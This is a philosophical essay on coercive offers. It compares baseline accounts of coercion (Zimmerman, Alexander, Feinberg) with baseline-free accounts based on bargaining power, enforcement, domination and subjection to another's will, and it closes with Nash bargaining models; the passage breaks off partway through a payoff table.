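In 1983, the law professor Lawrence Alexander argued in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* that Zimmerman's conditions make every offer coercive. If a university offered him $10,000 a week to teach, he would strongly prefer to write cheques on its bank account without teaching, and the university would actively prevent him. In the island case, the rival owner would stop Q from seizing the deeds to his factory, which she would much rather have than one of his jobs. The seller whose penicillin survived the accident stops customers from taking it without paying. Yet Zimmerman says neither man coerces anyone, so he must be using a narrower idea of prevention than the one he states.

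Alexander could see only three ways to distinguish between preventing Q from having something and merely not providing it. The first is to say that prevention requires an act, not just an omission, but the rival owner acts when he guards his safe. The second is to say that the owner has a right to what is in the safe, but then the account depends on rights after all. The third is to imagine the world without P. P prevents Q from having the better situation if she would have had it in that world, and merely does not provide it if she could not have had it without him.

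This last test works well for a factory that would not exist unless P had built it. But P did not make the land under the factory, and without him Q might have had it. So if she strongly prefers having the land to working for him, his wage offer coerces her. If Q has the land instead, her offer of work coerces P. If they divide it equally and each would strongly prefer to have had it all, each coerces the other. Alexander concluded that wage offers would often be coercive under both capitalism and socialism, and that people should argue about whether the distribution of property is just.

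Zimmerman replied in the same issue of the journal with *More on Coercive Wage Offers*. His first answer, about the preference condition, is that Q should compare accepting P's terms with trying to reach the better situation, which she might fail to do. As P's terms improve, trying becomes less attractive. Someone with a well-paid teaching job has little reason to risk it to try to obtain all of society's wealth. Zimmerman is not sure that an offer must be exploitative to be coercive, but he is reasonably certain that the less exploitative it is, the less coercive it is.

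His other answer is a stronger prevention condition. P must stop Q from producing or obtaining the better situation herself, alone or with other people's help, and not just from taking what he has. Suppose Q turns down the rival's job and starts building a boat to escape, using wood that nobody owns. If the rival's henchmen smash it, he meets this condition and his offer is coercive. The same is true if he guesses her plan and buys up all the wood first.

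Zimmerman accepts something close to Alexander's test of a world without P, but he adds two qualifications. The first concerns monopolies. When the customer, Q, arrives, the man who cornered the penicillin market and the man whose stock survived the accident act in the same way, since each refuses to give her any and stops her from taking it. Zimmerman therefore looks at how the seller became a monopolist. The seller prevents Q from obtaining penicillin in the stronger sense only if he acted beforehand to acquire the whole supply. If someone gave it to him, he merely exploits her.

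As with the moral baseline, two people can escape this condition by dividing the work, since the buyer could give his stock to his brother to sell. The condition also makes coercion depend on chance. If the buyer died and his brother inherited the stock, the same customers would go from being coerced to being exploited.

The other qualification covers a factory owner who built his own plant and is about to sell it, but refuses when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it as a cooperative. He wants workers to remain dependent on employers. Without him there would have been no factory, so on Alexander's test he is merely not providing one. Zimmerman disagrees, because the owner would have sold it in the normal course of events. Zimmerman compares the refusal to withholding food from a baby, which most people would call killing the child rather than letting it die.

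The stronger condition answers the example of the teacher, but Zimmerman cannot apply it without some idea of ownership. In both car cases, P has the car and is stopping Q from taking it. The thief's offer is coercive only if we can say that the car is Q's. Similarly, guarding a factory differs from smashing a boat partly because the factory belongs to the man guarding it, while the boat does not belong to the man smashing it. If ownership is a moral fact, the account is no longer neutral, but if it is only a legal fact, anyone who can change property law can change who coerces whom.

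### Whether only the earlier act coerces

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute between Zimmerman and those who think that only threats coerce may be largely about words. One can say that P coerces Q when he keeps her from a better bargaining position, and that his later offer merely exploits this coercion. On this description, the kidnapper coerces Q when he takes her to the island and exploits her when he offers her a job. The description fits Zimmerman's own remark that the kidnapper wrongs her twice, and it doesn't require saying that an offer can coerce.

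The choice between these descriptions might affect whether Q's consent is valid. According to Jeffrey Gauthier, virtually all social theorists agree that consent to a coercive offer is not legitimate. Suppose Q signs a five-year contract with the kidnapper, and a month later a ship arrives that could take her home. If his offer coerced her, she can ignore the contract. If only the kidnapping was coercive, it is less obvious why she can, since the kidnapping put her on the beach but didn't make her sign. She could demand compensation for the kidnapping and still, in principle, owe him five years of work.

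Nobody would accept that result, so a defender of the encyclopedia's description needs another principle, such as that P may not hold Q to an agreement he obtained by exploiting his own earlier coercion. Then both sides agree about the kidnapper's contract, and their dispute about him is only verbal. Nozick raised the similar question of whether P has coerced Q into not doing something if his earlier coercion made it impossible for her. The encyclopedia says he left this largely unanswered. Someone who thinks the kidnapper has coerced Q into not working on the mainland will naturally add that he has coerced her into working for him.

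The two sides disagree about the man who bought up the penicillin. On Zimmerman's account, his sale to Q is coercive. On the encyclopedia's description, the sale exploits earlier coercion only if there was some, but he had bought the penicillin from willing sellers. Q could still argue that her promise to pay is void because the price was so exploitative. Zimmerman thinks that if a passer-by agrees to rescue a drowning woman only in return for her life savings, her promise is probably as void as if she had made it to someone who had thrown her in. If Zimmerman is right, whether the penicillin buyer coerced Q doesn't settle whether she has to pay.

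The earlier act still matters even if the kidnapper is generous. Suppose he pays Q exactly what she would have earned on the mainland, and she has no ties there and likes the island. She no longer strongly prefers another situation, so by Zimmerman's conditions the job offer does not coerce her, and it doesn't exploit her either. But if she changes her mind after a month, it would be outrageous for him to hold her to the remaining years of the contract. The best explanation is that he brought her there by force, and the encyclopedia locates the coercion in that act. Garnett also gives weight to how P brought about the choice. P subjects Q to his will if he sabotages a bridge to make her take another road, but not if she takes that road because he warned her the bridge was unsafe.

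### Alternatives that P destroys for good

Zimmerman's conditions for wage offers require the better situation to be feasible "when the offer is made". The kidnapper's offer meets this condition because the mainland is still there, but an offer from someone who has completely destroyed the alternative may not.

Zimmerman's own historical example raises the problem. In the eighteenth century, many European workers moved from villages to crowded mills, and he thinks they may well have been better off before landowners enclosed the common land and village life broke up. He says that mill owners' offers were coercive as long as viable villages remained and the capitalist class prevented workers from returning to them. He supposes that productivity later rose so much that some workers were better off than they would have been if the villages had survived. For them, he says, mill work was no longer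 coercive compared with village life.

These descriptions leave out the period when the villages are gone but wages have not yet risen. In invented figures, starving is worth 0 to Q, a mill job is worth 30 at first and 70 later, and village life is worth 60 throughout. The last two columns of the table show whether the job offer is coercive if the mill owners deliberately ended village life. In one column, the offer is compared with what was feasible when they made it, and in the other, with what Q would have had without their interference.

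| Stage | Mill job | Village life | Feasible at the time of the offer | Without the owners' interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages survive, but owners stop workers returning | 30 | 60 | Coercive | Coercive |
| Villages gone, wages still low | 30 | 60 if they had survived | Not coercive | Coercive |
| Villages gone, wages high | 70 | 60 if they had survived | Not coercive | Not coercive |

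If feasibility depends on the options left when P makes the offer, a mill owner has a good reason to plough up the village instead of fencing it off. Zimmerman cannot want that result. That reading would also undermine his verdict in the life-jacket case, because nobody can put the jacket back in Q's boat by the time P offers to rescue her. The verdict makes sense only if feasibility depends on what Q would have now if P had not interfered.

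The reply to Alexander has the same weakness. Suppose life on the mainland is worth 100 to Q, the factory job 30, and drowning 0. If her boat has a 60 per cent chance of getting there, trying to escape is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she prefers it to the job. P then burns the best timber, and the boat she can build from the rest has only a 20 per cent chance. Trying to escape is now worth 20, so she prefers the job. If we judge the offer by her present chances, P has made it less coercive by making her escape more dangerous. To avoid this, we have to use the chances she would have had if he had left the timber alone.

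This repair brings back some of the guesswork of imagining a world without P, because someone must estimate how a village would have fared over decades in which it did not exist. Tretyakov (2018) offers some help in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, arguing that if P actively prevented an alternative, it was at least plausibly feasible. People rarely bother to destroy something that would have failed anyway. But P's interference is only evidence of feasibility, since a nervous factory owner might smash a boat that was not seaworthy. It also shows only that the alternative was possible at the time, not that it would have lasted.

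### When P shapes nearly everything

In a hypothetical valley, P owns the only factory, most of the houses and shops, and the road out. He has bought up any land that a competitor might have used. Q would strongly prefer to live in a valley with several employers and landlords. That was feasible, but P prevented it. He then offers her a fair price for her piano. Read literally, Zimmerman's conditions make this offer coercive, because they do not require any connection between what P blocked and what he is offering.

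The obvious remedy is to require that the blocked alternative would have left Q with less need for what P offers. Garnett restricts his account in a similar way. Someone with severe back pain is badly off, but that doesn't put her under P's control when he threatens to say something slightly mean, because the pain has nothing to do with the threat. The remedy works if Q is selling the piano because she is tired of it. It is less helpful if she is selling it to pay the rent and P set both her rent and her wages. The more of her life P has arranged, the easier it is to connect something he blocked to her reason for accepting his offer.

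P's offer is coercive only if Q also strongly prefers the alternative he blocked. If he pays well and charges little, she may not. Garnett likewise thinks that Q is free to refuse an offer to raise an already generous salary. P could therefore control the whole valley without coercing anyone, if he kept people comfortable. Their position would still be precarious, because he could raise the rents at any time and they would have nowhere else to go.

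When someone blocks the better alternatives, it may be a mistake to judge their offers one at a time. In *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, Galoob and Sheley describe coercive control, a form of abuse in which one person pervasively regulates another's choices. They note that it doesn't fit neatly into the usual legal model, in which a wrongful threat pressures the victim to do what the threat demands. An abuser who controls his partner's money, friends and transport might make her a hundred offers, some of them kind. Classifying each offer as coercive or harmless would miss the control that gives them all their force.

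A group can also block better alternatives. In a competitive labour market, a worker who lost one employer's offer could get the same wage from another. Zimmerman therefore says that such an offer coerces her only if we compare her position with a world in which no employer makes offers of that type. He also thinks that most of the important ways of preventing better alternatives are collective, such as breaking unions or lobbying against safety rules. In his reply to Alexander, he conceded that he had concentrated too much on coercers, and that an economic system might force people to accept wage offers even if no person or group was coercing them.

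Many of these effects are unintended. Tretyakov objects that employers may simply want better business conditions, in which case the harm to workers is at most a side effect. Suppose P builds a dam to generate electricity, knowing that it will dry out the farms downstream but wishing it wouldn't. A year later, he offers the ruined farmers work at low wages. If coercion requires Zimmerman's intention condition, P does not coerce the farmers. Otherwise he does, even though he would have built the dam if the valley had been empty.

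Garnett reserves the word "coercion" for what people do intentionally. A woman may have no choice but to cater to the wishes of a violent husband too self-absorbed to notice his effect on her. Garnett says she is subject to her husband's will, although her husband has not subjected her to it. Similarly, the farmers might accept that P never set out to make them dependent and still object to working on his terms.

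P's intentions can also change after the harm is done. If the dictator who feared a revolt keeps withholding his subjects' rights in order to bargain for the price, he meets the intention condition from then on. But if the soil has blown away and the builder of the dam cannot restore it, he has nothing left to withhold. A condition based on present intentions therefore again favours the person who did irreversible damage.

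When a firm offers a free service until its rivals close, it is also unclear whether it has prevented anything. On Alexander's test, the firm has prevented something, because Q would still have her old supplier if the firm did not exist. The answer is less clear on Zimmerman's stronger condition, because the firm did not stop anyone from selling accounting software or Q from buying it. Its rivals closed because their customers, including Q, left.

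Tretyakov finds the same difficulty in legal systems that displace older ways of settling people's affairs by working better. People worked to make these systems dominant, but no single person intended the overall result. He argues that if outperforming a rival counts as preventing people from using it, the prevention condition excludes almost nothing. If only deliberate obstruction counts, the condition no longer covers the labour markets Zimmerman designed it for.

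Some versions of the free service are easier to judge. If the firm buys its last competitor and shuts it down, it resembles the factory owner who buys up the wood for Q's boat. If the firm normally sells the programs it discontinues, but refuses to sell this one to an association of shopkeepers because it wants them to depend on its new terms, it is doing what Zimmerman's factory owner does to the workers' cooperative. But if the firm only gave away a better program until its competitors quit, it prevented Q from keeping her old supplier in the same sense that a good baker prevents people from buying bread at a shop he put out of business. Only a plan to exploit her later would distinguish the firm from the baker, and Zimmerman never decided whether such a plan was necessary.

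## Accounts of coercion that use no baseline

Some philosophers define coercion by facts such as how hard P presses Q or how much power he has over her, without comparing the result of refusing with any earlier or imagined situation. For example, if a man has bought up all the penicillin, a sick customer must pay his price or go untreated, and we can know this without knowing where she would have stood if he had left the market alone. P can still worsen Q's circumstances before he speaks, but on these accounts doing so usually adds to the pressure or the power, and so counts against him.

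### Pressure and control

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), wanted to know when someone's consent to a harmful or dangerous act is voluntary enough to count. He separates coercion from compulsion. A locked door makes leaving impossible, whereas a threat leaves Q able to refuse but puts a price on refusing. What the threat makes impossible is a combination, such as keeping both her money and her life. On his analysis, P coerces Q into consenting to something when:

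1. P demands that she consent.
2. P says that unless she does, he will cause or fail to prevent something she finds unwelcome.
3. P gives her some evidence that he can and will do as he says.
4. Unless he is bluffing, P has actively intervened to gain control of her options, so that she cannot both refuse and avoid the unwelcome consequence.
5. Q understands this, is frightened, and complies at least partly to avoid the consequence.

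To show how pressure varies, Feinberg lists ten demands, from pouring a cup of coffee to betraying one's fellow soldiers, and ten threats, from being momentarily annoyed to detonating a nuclear bomb. He gives each a cost to Q between 1 and 10, while warning that the numbers only illustrate a ranking. Then:

pressure = cost of what P threatens − cost of what P demands

"Pour me a coffee or I will bomb your city" scores 10 − 1 = 9. "Betray your comrades or I will be annoyed" scores 1 − 10 = −9. If Q gives in to the second threat, we should suspect that she wanted to betray them anyway.

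Feinberg sees a problem with this measure. A man threatens to break both a woman's legs unless she sleeps with him. If she rates the threatened harm at 10 and the demand at 9, the pressure is 10 − 9 = 1. If he demands only a cup of coffee, which she rates at 1, the pressure is 9. It seems absurd that he coerces her far more in the coffee case. Feinberg therefore considers measuring only how bad the threatened harm is, which is 10 both times. That troubles him too, because the woman facing the sexual demand is under strain from both the threat and the demand.

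P can manipulate the baseline by taking something from Q and offering it back, instead of threatening to take it. This does not change the first measure, the difference for Q between complying and refusing, but it does change the second, her loss from refusing. If the thing is worth 6 to her, that loss is 6 when she still has it and 0 when P has already taken it. Anyone who uses the second measure therefore needs a baseline, unless he judges how bad the consequence of refusing is in itself.

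In one of Feinberg's examples, which resembles the test cases, a chemical company recklessly dumps waste that endangers a neighbourhood and ruins the value of its houses. It then makes the frightened owners a paltry take-it-or-leave-it offer. Feinberg says their consent is less than voluntary because the company created the conditions that press them to sell. If a salvage dealer who had no part in the dumping makes the same offer, he presumably does not coerce them, though he may well exploit them. Feinberg does not require the intention condition that Zimmerman considered, since the company did not dump the waste in order to buy the houses. He also closes a loophole in the moral baseline. If two people plan together that one will threaten Q and the other will obtain her consent, it makes no difference to their guilt which of them spoke.

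The example of the millionaire who will pay for a child's surgery only if the mother sleeps with him also comes from Feinberg, who seems to relax the control requirement in discussing it. According to Kiener, Feinberg holds that an offer coerces when it rearranges Q's options so that she "has no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whether or not P controls her situation in any other way. The millionaire controls his own money, but he does not meet condition 4, because he did not intervene in the mother's life to gain power over her. She also had no way to get the surgery before he arrived.

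Without the control requirement, very tempting offers look coercive. Hume noticed this difficulty. In an example that Guzmán and Munger (2020) quote, he says that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fair fee is certainly bound to pay it, though his case is "not so much different" from that of a man who promises money to a robber. Feinberg can partly reply with the phrase "unacceptable consequence". Suppose life below 50 is unacceptable. If Q is at 70 and P offers her a way to reach 110, the pressure is 40, but she can refuse and still have an acceptable life. If she is at 30 and he offers her a way to reach 70, the pressure is also 40, but refusing would leave her below 50, so his offer coerces her.

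Under that reply, the lavish offer to a comfortable person is not coercive, but the surgeon's offer still is. A defender can answer that coercion does not by itself cancel the surgeon's fee. Feinberg thinks consent can be voluntary enough for one purpose and not for another, so justice might sometimes require a court to acquit P and still make him return Q's money. But if the defender gives this answer, we learn less about what should happen next from knowing that an offer is coercive.

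P can also exploit a fixed floor by leaving people at or just above it. The dictator's subject falls from 100 to 40 and gains 2 from each deal, so if the floor is 50, refusing any of the first five deals leaves her below it. From the sixth deal onwards, refusing no longer leaves her below the floor, so the dictator's offers stop being coercive, although he is still selling what he took. If he had taken eight rights instead of ten, she would have fallen only to 52, and none of his offers would have been coercive.

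The other cases are simpler. The second highwayman coerces the traveller because she will die if she refuses, whatever he told her earlier to expect. The ruler coerces the households that would go thirsty if they refused. The man who cornered the penicillin market coerces his customers, but without the control requirement, the man whose stock happened to survive an accident also coerces his. The free supplier probably coerces nobody, since doing the accounts by hand is a nuisance rather than a disaster.

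### Superior bargaining power

McGregor, in *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law*, argues that P can coerce Q in a market if P is in a stronger position and exploits the deprivation Q will face if she does not comply. McGregor compares the two parties with each other, whereas a baseline theorist compares Q's situation with another she might have been in. For example, an applicant who fails to agree terms with a firm of a thousand people may not have enough food, while the firm is only missing one worker.

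Anything P does to weaken Q widens this gap. The dictator who takes fifteen rights has more bargaining power than the one who takes ten, and McGregor's test reflects that. The penicillin buyer and the ruler also gained their advantage by leaving Q with no alternative. The highwayman has an even clearer advantage, since he loses only a purse if he and his victim fail to agree. The free supplier's advantage depends largely on how badly a shop fares without the software.

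The main objection is that McGregor blurs coercion and exploitation. The kidnapper and the rival factory owner have the same advantage over the woman on the beach, as do the two penicillin sellers over their customers. If power is enough for coercion regardless of its source, all four are coercing someone. Jeffrie Murphy, whom Feinberg quotes, warned that grim alternatives are often just "legitimate inequalities of fortune". He thought the law of contracts would be in serious moral trouble if such alternatives made agreements void. His example is a man who borrows from a friend at a reasonable rate of interest because medical bills are about to ruin him.

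McGregor can reply that the friend does not take advantage of the borrower, and that a surgeon does not take advantage of a wounded man by charging him the ordinary fee. But then whether P coerces Q depends on the price. Garnett points out that the destitute man who sells a kidney for $1,000 would have just as little choice if the buyer offered a million, though that would be much harder to call exploitation. McGregor also needs some standard of fair terms, perhaps the price Q would pay if there were several sellers. Applying this standard also involves a comparison, but P cannot lower the standard simply by making Q more desperate.

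We may lose little by treating the kidnapper and his rival alike. Gauthier argues that respecting a person's consent makes sense only if her options give her a reasonable prospect of promoting her interests, and the woman on the beach lacks that prospect whichever man she works for. Perhaps neither man should be able to hold her to five years of bad work.

### The power to enforce decisions

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that philosophers since Nozick have mistaken a common effect of coercion, pressure on the will, for coercion itself. In his view, P coerces Q when he uses, or threatens to use, power that lets him prevent most of what she might want to do. The clearest ways to prevent people from acting are to kill, injure, shackle or imprison them. Withholding food, shelter or tools can have the same effect, provided someone stops Q from taking them.

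Anderson explains in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* why his account needs no baseline. Suppose a bookseller asks a very high price for a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* that Q cannot bear to go without. Anderson can distinguish this from a robbery by comparing what the bookseller and a gunman have the power to do. A gunman can stop Q from doing almost anything, while the bookseller can only keep his book.

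Anderson does not judge coercion by the size of the penalty alone. A private club may fine its members more than a city charges for illegal parking, but he counts only the parking fine as an exercise of coercive power. The city can keep increasing the penalty until it stops the offender, whereas the club can do little to a member who no longer cares about belonging. Q can also be coerced without feeling any pressure. Few people in Western countries weigh the legal penalties before deciding not to smoke opium, because the state has made smoking it so difficult that the idea rarely occurs to them.

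Anderson also asks why threats work. Smith says he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones gives him $50. Baseline theorists usually assume that Jones must pay or lose the car, but perhaps he could lock it in his garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or call the police. If any of these would be safe and easy, Anderson thinks we could reasonably deny that Smith coerced him into paying. So whether P coerces Q can depend on whether P has removed Q's defences, even if he did so long before making any demand.

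How P gained his power also matters. If Q is stuck in a deep hole, the only person at the top can dictate terms to her. Anderson sees "a big difference" between finding her there through bad luck or her own foolishness and having dug the hole and pushed her in. He thinks society has more reason to worry about people who accumulate the power to disable others and then use it to weaken them. Innate advantages fall between these two cases. A large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals as long as he gives her meaningful assurances that he will not use his strength against her.

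The dictator and the ruler command the police, so on this account they coerce people from the moment they take away rights or close wells, and they still use the same power when they sell back what they took. Anderson says that offers do not generally use such power, but that if some offers are coercive, we would recognise them by their use of it. The second highwayman has a gun throughout, so the order of his statements is irrelevant. Anderson lists medical care, along with food, water, land, housing, banking, education and employment, among the goods that a monopolist could use to keep someone from pursuing most of her ends, so the penicillin buyer probably counts as coerced.

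Accounting software is not on the list, but Anderson suggests that control of banking, credit and payment services could be a new form of coercive power. The free supplier wants to process all of Q's card payments. If enough shops accept its terms, it may become the only firm through which a shop can take money, and its next demand might then be coercive even though its present one would not be.

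Anderson's account has most difficulty with control that does not depend on force or anything like it. A kidnapper who demands a ransom has power over the child, not over the parent who pays. Anderson answers that the kidnapper can coerce the parent too, because parents are obliged to protect their children. He does not think affection alone is enough. The owners of a rabbit called Toby announced online that they would cook him unless people paid them $50,000, and in Anderson's view they coerced nobody who paid. By the same reasoning, the woman who makes her partner choose between her and his religious community does not coerce him.

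### When one party controls nearly everything

Rivera (2014), in *Coercion and Captivity*, tests Nozick's and Anderson's accounts on prisoners, slaves and members of extreme cults. She defines a captor as someone who controls nearly all of another person's movements and choices and benefits from doing so. A toddler under constant supervision is therefore not a captive. Nozick had said that luring someone into an escape-proof room in New York makes them unfree to go to Chicago but does not coerce them into staying away. Rivera replies that the walls shape everything a prisoner later chooses. A prisoner eats, washes and exercises when the guards allow it because she cannot do these things anywhere else, and without the walls many of the guards' threats would mean little.

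Slavery in the United States raises the same problem for anyone who looks for coercion in particular threats. Masters threatened and beat people, but their power also came from laws and customs that kept slaves from owning property or supporting themselves as free people. It would be odd to say that a master coerced his slave only while threatening him. Rivera therefore prefers Anderson's account for captives held by walls or by law.

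Suppose a guard offers a prisoner an extra phone call if she washes his car, and the prison owes her only the calls she already gets. His proposal counts as an offer on both the predictive and the moral baseline. But Kiener reports an argument that confinement and the control of guards can make prisoners feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks or offers. Anderson's account can explain why it matters that the car is the guard's own. He says an official who keeps to her role does not personally coerce anyone, though the state may coerce through her. But an official who uses her powers for private ends, he says, is using them in a way suited to coercion.

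Cults are a harder case for both accounts. Rivera draws on the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's studies of "thought reform" in Communist China, which some students entered voluntarily. The group welcomed them warmly at first. Then teachers and fellow students criticised them increasingly harshly, and teachers told them that guilt was causing their sleeplessness and loss of appetite, and that only a full confession would relieve it. Eventually the students wrote scathing attacks on themselves and their families. They knew that reactionaries could face grim punishments, but the process relied mainly on their need to agree with the people around them.

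The captor wants submission itself, not some particular concession, so there is no bargain like "your money or your life." Rivera argues that Anderson's account also fits awkwardly, because the barriers are inside the captive, who obeys to escape her own shame and distress. She may eventually stop wanting to leave, and then her captor no longer needs to coerce her. Anderson could answer that the captor first had to control whom she met and what she heard, which is a broad restriction on what she could do. Lifton's evidence gives this answer some support, because in most cases the new beliefs did not last once people left the controlled surroundings.

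### Power that nobody checks

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who revived republican political thought, objects to power over other people even when its holder is kind. As Garnett summarises his view, P dominates Q if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a gentle master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because his master continues to let him. The same objection applies to the valley where P owns nearly everything but keeps people comfortable, because their comfort depends on his goodwill.

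In the test cases, P's domination of Q begins before he makes his proposal, and usually while she is still doing well.

| Case | When P begins to dominate Q | Q's position at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | When nobody can stop him cancelling rights | She has all her rights |
| Second highwayman | When he has her at gunpoint | She has her purse and her life |
| Penicillin buyer | When he owns the whole supply and may refuse anyone | She may not be ill yet |
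| Free supplier | When its rivals have closed | She has the program for free |
| Ruler | When he can change the law by decree | She draws water for free |

A baseline theorist has to decide whether and when P lowered Q's position. Pettit objects to P's power to lower it at will, even if P never uses that power. The two views therefore suggest different remedies. A court that refuses to enforce the dictator's bargains helps his subjects after he has taken their rights, but a constitution he cannot override would protect them before he tries. For the shopkeeper, a surviving competitor or a binding promise from the free supplier might provide similar protection.

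Domination is a standing relation between two people, so knowing that it exists does not tell us whether a particular proposal is a threat or an offer. Suppose a kind master offers his slave a good price for a carving. The next day he says that he will whip the slave unless he hands over another. He dominates the slave equally on both days, so something else must explain why only the second proposal is a threat. A republican can accept this and say that Pettit was explaining what it is to be unfree, not which agreements bind.

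Garnett reports that Pettit defines interference narrowly, as intentional or negligent prevention, so an offer Q can refuse interferes with her only if it mesmerises her. On this view, being open to offers like the $1,000 for a kidney does not make a destitute man a victim of domination. Garnett suggests that republicans could avoid this result by replacing Pettit's idea of interference with that of subjecting someone to one's will.

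### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad condition

Garnett separates coercion that wrongs Q by violating her rights from the bad condition of being subject to someone else's will. He recognises several ways of subjecting a person, including physical force and indoctrination, but gives a full analysis only of the one that works by arranging her options. Slightly simplified, Garnett holds that Q has been subject to P's will in doing something if:

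1. She did it because she believed it was her only way to avoid something worse than a certain threshold.
2. P acted to get her to do it, either by helping to make that belief true or, if it was false, by helping to give it to her.
3. P was not moved solely by considerations that also moved Q.

Under the last condition, ordinary kindness does not count as subjecting someone to one's will. If P gives Q a painkiller to relieve her agony, she has no reasonable choice but to take it, yet P does not subject her to his will, because they both want her pain to stop. If the pill is an untested drug and P also wants to see whether it works, he subjects her to his will with respect to the test, unless she shares that aim.

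A person can be subject to someone's will without having fewer options. Garnett imagines a prisoner so used to jail that the outside world terrifies her. A corrupt warden tells her that unless she informs on other inmates, he will have her released immediately. Release would give her far more options than she has now, but if she informs, the warden has coerced her.

P can satisfy the second condition without having caused Q's need. The kidney buyer did not make the seller poor, but by making his offer he helped make selling the kidney the seller's only way to avoid starving. In this sense both penicillin sellers coerce their customers. Whether they also coerce them in the sense of wronging them depends on what the sellers owe their customers. In the last case in the table, which is Garnett's, a customs official threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties, which would cost $110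 to replace, unless the traveller pays a $100 bribe.

| Case | Does P wrong Q by coercing her? | Is Q subject to P's will? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Yes | Yes, if refusing leaves her badly enough off |
| Second highwayman | Yes | Yes |
| Penicillin buyer | Only if he must sell at a fair price | Yes |
| Seller whose stock survived an accident | Only if he must sell at a fair price | Yes |
| Free supplier | No, unless it promised to continue | Only if she believes she cannot manage without the program |
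| Ruler | Yes, if he owes her the water | Yes, if she has no other source |
| Customs official | Yes | No |

The traveller can demand his $100 back, but he could easily have given up the tie. Garnett suggests that clear cases, like the highwayman's, involve both kinds of coercion, and that people's intuitions differ when only one is present.

This could resolve part of the dispute about the millionaire. Wertheimer denies that the mother is a victim of coercion, and Feinberg says that she is. Both can be right if Wertheimer uses "coercion" for a wrong done to her and Feinberg uses it for a bad condition she is in. Garnett makes the same point about employers who offer dangerous, badly paid work to people with no other way to make a living. Defenders of capitalism, who say that such employers violate nobody's rights, and socialists, who say that the workers are subject to their employers' will,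 can both be right. They would still disagree about which of these facts matters more in judging an economic system.

Garnett's distinction does not settle what duties P has to Q as a result of how he gained his power. The kidnapper and his rival may both subject the woman on the beach to their wills, but only the kidnapper owes her a passage home, and we need a claim about rights to explain why.

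P may also be able to end Q's subjection without restoring what he took from her. Garnett accepts that if two employers both make Q acceptable offers, she is subject to neither man's will, because she can refuse either. So the kidnapper could stop subjecting her to his will through his job offer by inviting a decent competitor to the island, although she would be no closer to home. Garnett responds to a similar worry about workers by saying that competition between employers does make work less coercive, and that a whole class of employers might count as having a will of its own. For the woman on the beach, a simpler answer is that the kidnapper still holds her there by force.

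Changing what Q wants is less likely to help P. Garnett grants that someone who sincerely comes to value poverty, such as a Franciscan monk, is no longer subject to the will of people offering money. But he does not let P rely on motives that P has instilled in Q by manipulation or indoctrination, and he counts both methods as coercion in their own right. The father who trained his children to want only to serve him has therefore already coerced them, even if he never makes them a proposal.

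## What a party gains by controlling the fallback

Most economists who study bargaining ask how P and Q will divide what they can gain by agreeing, not whether P coerces Q. The division depends on the fallback, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. If P can make Q's fallback worse, he can often expect better terms from her. Economic models show how much better, and that some ways of hurting Q gain him nothing.

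A fallback is the result of refusing, however that result came about. It is different from the baseline used to tell threats from offers. A rational Q accepts anything better than her fallback, even if P made that fallback terrible, so these models predict what she will agree to but do not settle whether the agreement should bind her.

### Nash's bargaining solution

The standard model comes from the American mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and who each know exactly what the other wants. His solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

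(P's payoff − P's fallback) × (Q's payoff − Q's fallback)

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties never choose an outcome if another would make both better off, and they do equally well if their positions are identical. The result does not depend on the units used to measure each person's preferences, and removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change it.

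Suppose P and Q have 10 units to divide, and both value every unit equally. The product of their gains is largest when they gain the same amount, so each gets their fallback plus half of their combined gain from agreeing. If both fallbacks are 0, each gets 5.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to cover threats. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations fail. They then bargain as before, and their fallback is the result of carrying out both declarations.

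Suppose P declares that without a deal he will do something that makes him lose 1 and Q lose 5. Their fallbacks are now −1 and −5. If they agree, they avoid these losses and still have 10 to divide, so their total gain is 10 − (−6) = 16. Each gains 8, which leaves P with 7 and Q with 3.

Now suppose P does irreversible damage before they talk. The fallbacks are again −1 and −5, but an agreement adds only the 10 units. Each party gains 5, so P ends with 4 and Q with 0. Q is worse off than before, but P still gets only half of the 10 and has lost 1 by hurting her.

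| | P's fallback | Q's fallback | Joint gain from agreeing | P gets | Q gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Damage that an agreement cancels | −1 | −5 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Permanent damage | −1 | −5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

P gains from lowering the fallback here only because an agreement can undo the damage. If the agreement undoes a fraction *f* of both losses, he gets 4 + 3*f*, which is more than 5 only if *f* is greater than a third.

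An agreement can undo damage even if it doesn't restore what P destroyed. The dictator gives back the rights he took. The factory owner who burned the timber for Q's boat cannot restore it, but the job he offers spares her some of the harm of having no way home. In both cases, Q suffers the full loss only if she refuses. If the dictator had instead killed his subjects' relatives, no deal could bring them back, and the killings would improve his terms only by making people believe his next threat.

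### How much a threat is worth

If P can threaten a loss of *b* to Q at a cost of *a* to himself, and an agreement cancels both, his share rises by (*b* − *a*)/2. So the threat pays whenever it would hurt her more than him. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give a general formula for two people who can pay each other, which they credit to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley:

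P gets ½*s* + ½*d*, and Q gets ½*s* − ½*d*

Here *s* is the largest total the two can achieve, and *d* is the margin by which P would beat Q if each tried only to finish ahead of the other. In the example above, *s* is 10 and *d* is −1 − (−5) = 4, which gives the same 7 and 3.

Threat power can be hard to see. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, P chooses a row and Q a column.

| | Q chooses left | Q chooses right |
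|---|---|---|
| P chooses top | P 2, Q 1 | P −1, Q −2 |
| P chooses bottom | P −2, Q −1 | P 1, Q 2 |

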